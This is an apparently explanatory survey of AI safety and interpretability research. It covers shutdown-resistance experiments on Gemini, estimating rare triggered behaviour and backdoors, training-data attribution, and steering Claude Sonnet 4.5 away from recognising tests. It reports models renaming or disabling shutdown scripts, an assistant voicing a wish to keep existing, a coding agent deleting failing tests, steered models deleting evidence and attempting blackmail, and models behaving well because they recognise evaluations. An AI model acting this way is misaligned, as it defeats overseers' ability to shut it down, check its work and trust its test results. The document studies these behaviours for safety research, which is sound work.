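Gemini runs a command called next_task in a computer terminal to receive maths problems one at a time. It has to continue until it receives the message "Done" and then submit all its answers. When it requests the third problem, it also receives a warning that running next_task again will shut it down. If it follows its instructions and runs the command again, it can never submit its answers.

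The team counted Gemini as complying only if its next action was to run next_task. With the original instructions, it did so in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the other 93%, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, so not all of those runs were sabotage. The team then told Gemini in the first message that a shutdown notice might appear and that it must comply. Compliance rose to 84%, but in some of the remaining runs Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

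To find out why, the researchers read Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. This suggested that Gemini did not know which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. The hypothesis predicts that Gemini will comply if the prompt settles the conflict, and also if there is no conflict. A strong survival drive predicts that it will go on resisting, especially if the shutdown is permanent. The results fitted the first hypothesis:

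| Instructions to Gemini | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and keep running next_task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini and that Gemini will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request arriving only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

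Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions, in 500 runs each.

This is strong evidence that the wording of the instructions caused most of the resistance in this setting. The evidence holds even if Gemini's written reasoning was inaccurate, because the reasoning only supplied the hypothesis and the new prompts tested it.

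The successful prompt made two changes at once, though, so the edit was not minimal. The team had added the reminder to keep running next_task after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from this reminder rather than from the statement about precedence. Testing each change alone would have separated their effects. Either way, the explanation is unclear instructions, so the lack of separate tests does little to support the idea of a survival drive.

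A perfect score in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about three in 1,000. Other wordings work less well. Palisade's own clarified prompts raised compliance but did not eliminate resistance, and they were also less effective than the new prompts in Google DeepMind's version of the experiment. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resist even with the successful wording.

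It is also unclear whether Gemini took the threat seriously. It considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures that followed an explicit warning. One reader still found the resistance strange, and compared it to hiding your pen in a maths quiz after being told to let someone take it. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because players assume a sudden announcement is part of the game. If Gemini saw the situation this way, its good behaviour under the threat of replacement is weaker evidence about what it would do if the threat were real.

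In the most serious objection, the critic accepts the results but disputes what they mean. Being shut down would make almost any goal harder for a model to achieve, so a capable model has a reason to resist shutdown. The critic thinks Gemini followed this logic to finish its maths problems, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighed it. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might discover. The team member replied that resisting shutdown to complete an assigned task is different from wanting to survive in general. If developers can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, and the model obeys them, the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid.

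The two largely agree about which input produced the behaviour, but disagree about how future models will weigh instructions against goals. The study concludes that a mild preference for survival is still possible, but that this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

### Searching for inputs that nobody has tried

Google DeepMind's researchers could edit a prompt that they already knew caused trouble. Researchers studying a rare behaviour may not have such a prompt. Running the model on random inputs will not help if only one in a billion triggers the behaviour and they have time for only a hundred thousand runs.

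Automated search improves the odds of finding an input that produces an unwanted output. A program starts with some text, uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make that output most likely, tries one and repeats. Attackers use this method to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Developers add the inputs they find to the training data, which is called adversarial training. But a model trained against one search method often remains vulnerable to another.

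A successful search proves that a trigger exists, but not how common such triggers are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turn searching into a way to estimate this, using a technique called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the normal probability of an input and *q*(*x*) its probability under a search that favours likely triggers. Then

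P(behaviour) = E over *q* of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if *x* triggers the behaviour, and 0 if not]

If the search makes a trigger 10,000 times more common than normal, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. However strongly the search favours triggers, the estimate is correct on average as long as the search can produce every trigger.

Wu and Hilton tested this on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They used an arbitrary token in place of a dangerous behaviour and asked how often the model would rank it first on random text of a given kind, such as a string of English words or Python code. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured those probabilities by running the model about four billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

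Researchers have compared two versions of importance sampling. The simpler one separately raises the probability of each token that makes the behaviour more likely, so it can miss behaviour triggered only by a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end of a text. The other searches possible texts by changing one token at a time, and can find such combinations.

The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's activations without looking for a trigger. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the output for *n* random inputs and split each into two parts, *a* and *b*. They combined every *a* with every *b*, which gives *n*² artificial examples from *n* real ones, or about four billion from 65,000. A sorting step avoids checking them one by one. The estimate is the share of artificial examples that would produce the chosen token.

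Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. On this evidence, searching works better for small models and simple inputs. ARC, where Wu and Hilton did this work, still prefers to develop methods that use a model's internals, because a search that finds no trigger yields no examples to count.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour today, a search over inputs would have to produce convincing news from 2032, and a capable model might notice any inconsistency. The search would be harder still if the model misbehaved only when the hash of its input began with a long run of zeros. A hash function turns a text into a string of digits that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to work backwards from, so even an excellent search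 could do little better than guess.

Estimating how often a model misbehaves is easier than finding an input that triggers the misbehaviour, because it requires only a distribution of inputs that includes some triggers. For example, someone could write news stories dated 2032 and fill in the president's name and other details at random, so that a few happen to be convincing. Suppose researchers then found that the model misbehaves only if three neurons, each responding to a different detail, are all active. An algorithm could estimate how often that happens without producing a convincing story.

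This is the reasoning behind ARC's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, in which three million runs replace about 10¹⁸. It works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². Three million runs might reveal a complete overlap, but they could easily miss a weaker one that still made the failure thousands of times more likely. Showing that the conditions are independent therefore requires understanding the model's structure.

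Wu and Hilton's extrapolation relies on a similar assumption. They choose the parts *a* and *b* to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events as a result. They also confirmed that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero.

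Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, generates new ones near them and repeats. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are increasingly demanding thresholds, then

P(behaviour) = P(reach *L*₁) × P(reach *L*₂ given *L*₁) × …

Nine stages that each keep one activation in ten can therefore measure a probability of one in a billion. The weakness is that the new activations come from a statistical model of typical activations, and that model may be wrong in the rare cases that matter.

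Parulekar and Liu compared this method with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the same small transformers. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was more accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with the extrapolation for the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the extrapolation could score better because its errors are mostly overestimates. Someone checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the extrapolation, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure.

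ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. One process would look for the distribution of inputs that makes a catastrophe most likely, while another would adjust the model to make a catastrophe less likely. If the estimates come from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since it can only reduce the risk from triggers that the search has found. Training on an estimate based on the model's internals could also reduce the risk from triggers that nobody has found.

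The plan requires a detector that recognises a catastrophe in a model's output, which is much harder than recognising one token, and a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it. The plan also requires distributions that contain the triggers. In Hilton's example, random names help only if the process that writes the news stories varies the president's name.

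## Where in training a behaviour came from

An investigator may know which instruction led a coding agent to delete a failing test without knowing why the agent responds to that instruction that way. The tendency came from training. Researchers usually investigate its origin by asking how the model would differ if certain examples had been absent from its training data.

### Retraining without an example

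Leave-one-out attribution finds the effect of a training example *z* on a behaviour by retraining the model without *z* and measuring how much the behaviour changes. Researchers can measure the behaviour with any number *f* computed from the model, such as the probability that the model deletes the test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this effect the gold standard, but infeasible to compute. Measuring it for every document in a training set of a billion would take a billion more training runs.

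The best-known approximation in training-data attribution is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. Instead of removing *z*, it asks what would happen if *z* counted very slightly more in training. If θ* stands for the parameters that minimise the average training loss, the rate at which *f* changes with the weight of *z* is

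influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(*z*, θ*) is the gradient of the example's loss. It gives the direction in which changing the parameters would make the model worse at predicting *z* most quickly.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the whole training set curves around θ*. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change in directions where the total loss would rise steeply, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat.
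- ∇*f*(θ*) converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in the behaviour.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters so as to lower the loss on *z*, which is the opposite direction to its gradient.

With *N* training examples, multiplying the influence of a training example *z* by 1/*N* estimates the effect of adding another copy of *z*, and multiplying it by −1/*N* estimates the effect of removing *z*.

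A model with one parameter can learn the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each. Suppose the average is 10 and one of the numbers is 110. The Hessian H is 1 and the gradient for that number is 10 − 110 = −100, so its influence on the parameter is +100. Removing it should therefore lower the average by 100/100 = 1. The true average of the other 99 numbers is 8.99, a fall of 1.01, so the estimate is nearly exact.

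### Where the approximation fails

A neural network violates the assumptions behind this calculation. Many settings of its parameters may be equally good, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. The loss can therefore curve downwards in some directions or be flat in others, and if it is flat in any direction, H has no inverse. Researchers deal with this by replacing H with a version that has no negative curvature and adding a small constant to its diagonal.

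Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the repaired formula often matches leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. It is a good approximation to the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit *z* slightly better or worse, while penalising any other change in its outputs and parameters. They argue that this is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But it gives little information about how the model might have developed if it had been trained without *z* from the start.

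*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) shows that influence functions can predict the effect of fine-tuning on slightly altered data for only a limited number of steps, after which the actual and predicted parameters diverge.

Chance sets another limit. Training twice on the same data produces two different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the average error of any prediction *f̂* into two parts:

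E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + Var(*f*)

A better method can reduce only the first term, because the second is variation between training runs, which the data doesn't explain. Most attribution methods therefore estimate how a new model trained without *z* would behave on average, but an investigator usually wants to know about the one model that misbehaved.

### The first use on large language models

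The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) still estimated influences in a model of that size at Anthropic. They used EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's share of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

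Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's reply when it was asked to consent to being shut down. The assistant had written that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction passage in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers concluded that such replies probably come from imitating similar characters and not from sophisticated planning.

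They also found that a training text had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero.

These results were an important demonstration, but they are weak evidence about how the model would have behaved if it had been retrained on different text. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team instead tested how well its estimates answered the question about an adjusted model that Bae and colleagues had identified. It also searched only part of the training text and left out the attention layers. The assistant that wrote the reply was a larger, fine-tuned model, so the influences show how a model could become able to produce such a reply before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant produced it.

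### Accuracy against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids most of the approximations. It fixes the random choices in training, so that the same data always produce the same model. It then works backwards through every training step and adds up how much each example's weight affected the final output through that step. The sum is the exact derivative of this particular model's output with respect to that weight.

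MAGIC predicts what a model's loss would be if some of its training data were removed. To test it, researchers removed a random 1% of the data, retrained the model, and repeated this with other random subsets. They then measured the correlation between the rankings of the predicted and actual losses, where 1 is perfect. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while two popular older methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25.

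MAGIC is still a linear estimate, so it becomes less accurate as the share of training data removed grows towards 20%. It also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on training, and developers may have to alter their training procedure to ensure this. The main obstacle is that explaining one output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is practical for a short fine-tuning run, but hardly for the pre-training of a leading model, and an investigator would have to repeat the computation for each further output.

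Other researchers accept less accuracy in return for less computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* adjusts two copies of the finished model in opposite directions, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to models that have been fine-tuned after pre-training, which Grosse and colleagues had left to future work. Its comparison of speed and accuracy used a network with only about 1.6 million parameters.

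### Tracing text and tracing influence

A search engine is a much simpler way to look for the source of a model's output. BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It can find training documents that state what a model has just written, but it does not examine the model, so it cannot show whether those documents influenced the output. The model may have already learned a fact from many other documents, and the search can miss documents that helped the model learn the fact without stating it.

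Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, separated the two by retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again after removing every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). If only the original model could tell right from wrong on a test sentence, it must have learned the difference from the removed text. They then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. The best results for the models trained on the most data were:

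| What the team removed | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Certain questions, such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative, such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | Up to 30% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly and tied with the best influence method on the questions, but did worse on the rest.

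A low score in this table is not always a mistake, because many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant. A model can also learn to match "boy" with "his" from "The boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a parallel study by William Dai and others, which removed the most influential sentences that lacked the grammatical form in question. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of sentences at random, so at least some of this indirect evidence mattered.

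Facts are harder to trace. On Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Removing the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned one, lowered the model's accuracy on facts with enough support in the text only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some supporting text probably escaped the filter, and a model can also guess a fact from related ones it has learned. In either case, the sentences found to state a fact don't fully explain why the model gets it right.

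### Thousands of small causes

Leave-one-out attribution works worst when a behaviour has many small causes. If a thousand articles state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, each would score close to zero, like the two redundant sentences in the coding agent's instructions.

Most replies appear to draw on many training texts. In Grosse and colleagues' units, an influence of 1 means that adding a copy of a text would multiply the probability of the model's whole reply by about 2.7. For the eight replies they examined this way, no training text had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. If training made a reply e⁵⁰ times more likely and no text contributed more than 0.1, at least 500 texts must have contributed. Influence was still unequal, and in the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on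 the reply.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that repetition also makes the estimates themselves worse. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time, but with 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents were among its top 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

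Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual loss. If a model gives a token probability *p*, the gradient of that loss contains a factor of 1 − *p*. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of its weight, even if it is the word that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then reduces its contribution further. They removed the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, which raised the simplest method's score from 1% to 100% in one setting.

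The correction for confidence also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that the corrected TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model reduced its accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% for the original TRAK. This is better evidence than a retrieval score because it directly measures how the model performs without those documents. It also shows that some earlier failures came from poor estimates, not from the lack of a traceable cause.

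A single document has little effect on a model when a thousand others repeat its content, and better estimates of its influence don't change that. It is then more useful to measure the effect of a group, such as all the articles from one source or all the tasks with a certain scoring rule. Researchers sometimes have enough compute to retrain a model without a few such groups, but never enough to do this for every document.

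### Comparing training stages

The largest groups are the stages of training. Developers typically pre-train a model on general text, fine-tune it on example conversations, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. If they save a copy after each stage, they can give every copy the same test. The changes add up exactly:

*f*(final model) = *f*(first copy) + the sum of the changes in *f* at each later stage

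Suppose the coding agent deletes failing tests in none of its runs after pre-training, 1% after fine-tuning and 20% after reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The last stage added 19 percentage points. This comparison is coarse, but it requires no Hessian and no retraining, and developers can use it to decide which data to inspect first. They can then repeat only that stage without the suspect tasks, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

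The comparison may not fully explain where the behaviour came from, because a training stage may only bring out what an earlier one taught. Venhoff and Arcuschin, for example, found that a model could correct itself before its reasoning training. Reinforcement learning might likewise reward a trick that the agent first encountered in programmers' forums. Removing either the forum text or the reinforcement learning might then have prevented the behaviour, so the 19 points measure what the last stage added to this particular starting model.

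Comparing a model's activations before and after a training stage can also reveal what the stage was about, even to someone who has never seen its data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on random text, take the difference between their activations on the first few tokens, and add it to the model as a steering vector. The model then writes text similar in format to the fine-tuning data, although the random text was unrelated to that data. This result concerns fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which leaves a strong and uniform bias. A commercial chatbot's training covers many subjects and may leave a less readable bias.

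### Blocking a concept during training

Removing examples cannot answer every question about origins. In Casademunt and Juang's project, no subset of the data would have shown what the model learns without the misleading cue, so they blocked the concept inside the model instead. If *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, removing it from an activation *h* gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

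When this step runs throughout fine-tuning, the model cannot lower its loss by relying on *v* and must fit the same data another way. The experiment also tests where a behaviour came from, because if blocking a concept prevents the behaviour, the model would otherwise have learned it through that concept.

The change might also have helped for an unrelated reason, for example because any interference prevents a model from fitting its data too closely. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) controlled for this by blocking different sets of sparse autoencoder features while fine-tuning a medical model. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, whereas blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the choice of concept mattered. However, the method requires researchers to suspect a concept in advance and find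 a direction or feature that represents it.

### Harmless-looking data

Training data can change a model's character without containing anything a reader would object to. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A developer who read every document might therefore be unable to tell which ones caused the misalignment.

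This case is difficult for text tracing because there may be no harmful passage to find. Influence functions have an advantage in principle, because they depend on what an example does to the parameters and not on how it reads. But researchers have to choose *f* well, because if they use the probability of one bad answer, the top examples may simply share its subject. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found this problem and traced a trait more directly by replacing the loss with a measure of the concept itself.

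Even a perfect ranking of the examples would leave out part of the cause. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as wrong advice on one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) shows that a model can learn to misbehave only on that subject if training penalises changes to its answers elsewhere. Without the penalty, it learns the general version, which fits the data with a lower loss, is more robust to disturbance and has more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text. The fine-tuning data started the change, but what the model had already learned determined how far it spread. For preventing such misalignment, whether the same documents would have had this effect on a different starting model is therefore at least as relevant as which documents caused it.

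### Filtering, repair and accountability

A developer choosing data for the next model can tolerate many errors in attribution, as long as the selected data produce a better model on average. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for such decisions, and compare it with other ways of choosing data that use the same resources. It warns that the examples that most influenced the last model may not be the best ones for training the next. Attribution is more useful if it explains why those examples had their effect, because developers can apply the explanation to data they have not yet collected.

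Repairing an existing model requires more, because the developer has to know how a particular change to the data will affect the model. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. The paper therefore compares deleting the selected examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. For the coding agent, rewriting would mean keeping the programming tasks but replacing answers that delete a test with ones that report its failure. This would preserve the useful part of each example, which deletion would lose.

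Developers can also fix a behaviour without knowing exactly what caused it. Anthropic reports that it was unsure at first why its Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests of AI agents, or which fixes would work beyond the scenarios it had caught. It later revised its safety training and saw large improvements in newer models.

Attribution must be most accurate when it is used to hold people accountable, since someone may lose money or a reputation over the result. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence scores could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. Some disputes also depend on how influence is defined. If two publishers supplied identical articles, an influence function gives both the same score. Zhang and colleagues note that TracIn, which adds up effects over the whole course of training, can distinguish the copies by when they were used in training, but neither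 score determines which publisher deserves to be paid.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the parties to name a method in advance and to confirm its main findings by retraining. For a leading model, the retraining would have to use a much smaller substitute, but Grosse and colleagues found that influence patterns change considerably with model size.

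## What a model represents while it works

Even if investigators find the training tasks that taught a coding agent to delete failing tests, they still don't know what the agent was computing when it deleted a particular test. It may have represented the user's likely objection and gone ahead anyway, or the objection may have played no part. The evidence is in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token.

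Let *h* be one of the agent's activations and *f*(*h*) the output that follows from it. Information about the objection is decodable if a simple function of *h*, such as a probe, can predict on new cases whether the user would object. The model uses that information if editing it changes what the model does, so that

*f*(*h*′) ≠ *f*(*h*)

where *h*′ is the same activation with only the part about the objection altered.

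### One passage, five tasks

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, clearly shows the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, a direction standing for the word "Spanish" was active whatever they asked the model to do with the text. They then swapped the activation's component along that direction with its component along the direction for "French" and changed nothing else.

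| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

A probe for "Spanish" would have succeeded in every row, and only the swap shows that the last two tasks don't depend on the representation the probe detects. Continuing the text still requires information about the language, so the model must get it from another representation. An intervention therefore tests whether the model uses one particular representation, and a negative result does not mean that the model makes no use of the information.

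A decoding method can also miss information that the model is using. Language models keep track of how long a line of text is so that they can break the next line in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the method that had found "Spanish" found no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line contained, the method did find numbers, and replacing the representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

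### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give a model the chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80% of them it said that the situation looked like a test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have become better behaved, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic's researchers tried to find out which. They first compared the finished model with an early version from the same training run. On the honeypots, the sparse autoencoder feature whose activity had grown most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". This showed that something related to recognising tests had become easier to decode, but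 not that it affected the model's behaviour.

To test that, they collected 14 directions that might represent such recognition. Ten were autoencoder features, including "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the model's activations on the second from those on the first gave a steering vector *v*. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction at every token:

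*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

They chose the strength α by trial and error, because a weak push does nothing and a strong one makes the model incoherent. Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Some directions also led to misaligned actions, though most produced them in 1–5% of the scenarios or not at all. The highest rates were:

| Test | How often the unsteered model called it a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective steering |
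|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot test, the model reads company emails showing that it has been sharing confidential material and could delete the evidence unseen. It normally refused to delete it. When the researchers steered the model away from the idea of testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect what a model does even when it doesn't write about it.

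To check whether any strong disturbance might make the model misbehave, Anthropic repeated the honeypot experiment with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same size as the selected ones. Mentions of tests fell by less than with the selected features, and the model took no misaligned actions. The researchers also excluded garbled responses from their counts.

These checks are good but incomplete, because the vectors from pairs of prompts were not scaled to the same size as the random features. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the most effective vector came from one of these pairs. Anthropic's researchers also could not rule out that their vectors mixed recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well, although the prompts contain nothing about good or bad conduct. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which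 is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour, so the steering may also have impaired its reasoning.

The researchers also examined 1,000 ordinary responses, generated without steering, from the early version of the model, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This supports the causal explanation, but it also means these features explain little of the variation in the model's behaviour.

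The 8–9% is best read as showing that the original 0% depended partly on the model recognising the tests. It is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the steering may have removed only part of the recognition or had other effects, and the figure is the highest of 14 attempts. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, also could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to such recognition (Fortune, 2025). Some of the improvement over Sonnet 4 was real, since even the steered model misbehaved less often.

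The researchers learned this while understanding very little about the model. They did not know how it recognises a test or how recognising one affects its choices. Nanda and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass, whereas Anthropic's researchers point out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles. On either account, good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so nobody had to settle which was correct to reach that conclusion.

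The vector did not have to be precise either, because it only had to disturb the recognition enough for some misbehaviour to show. Concluding that the model was well behaved would have required much more, because if no vector had changed anything, the researchers might have picked the wrong directions.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for "Spanish" with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For one layer of the network, they calculate

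*J* = E[∂*h*final/∂*h*]

where *h* is the activation at that layer for some token, and *h*final is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. E is the average over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text and keeps the model's general disposition to say a word.

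A language model has a table, *W*, that turns its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying an earlier activation by *J* and then by *W* (with a rescaling step in between) gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to promote. Each word has a corresponding direction, and the J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a small number of these directions can reproduce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

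For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

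The researchers used the same kind of test as replacing Texas with California to ask whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split this representation into the part inside the J-space, typically 10–15% of it, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When they also held the J-space fixed, so that later layers could not copy the change into it, the 28% fell to 6%. Most of what a probe could decode about the middle step therefore had little influence on the answer except through the J-space.

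The team also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers. In the most extensive version of this ablation, the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

The J-lens supports the earlier finding about tests. In six versions of a scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most of the other 167 runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The earlier method subtracted prompts, while this one selects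 words from a readout, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result came from a badly chosen vector.

Researchers used the same kind of removal to test whether new representations caused a model's behaviour to improve after training. They trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct. Its dishonesty score when reporting on failed searches for software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody interrupted it in the evaluation. Words such as "honestly" also became more active in its J-space. Removing 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test of deception, removing such words reversed less of the improvement.

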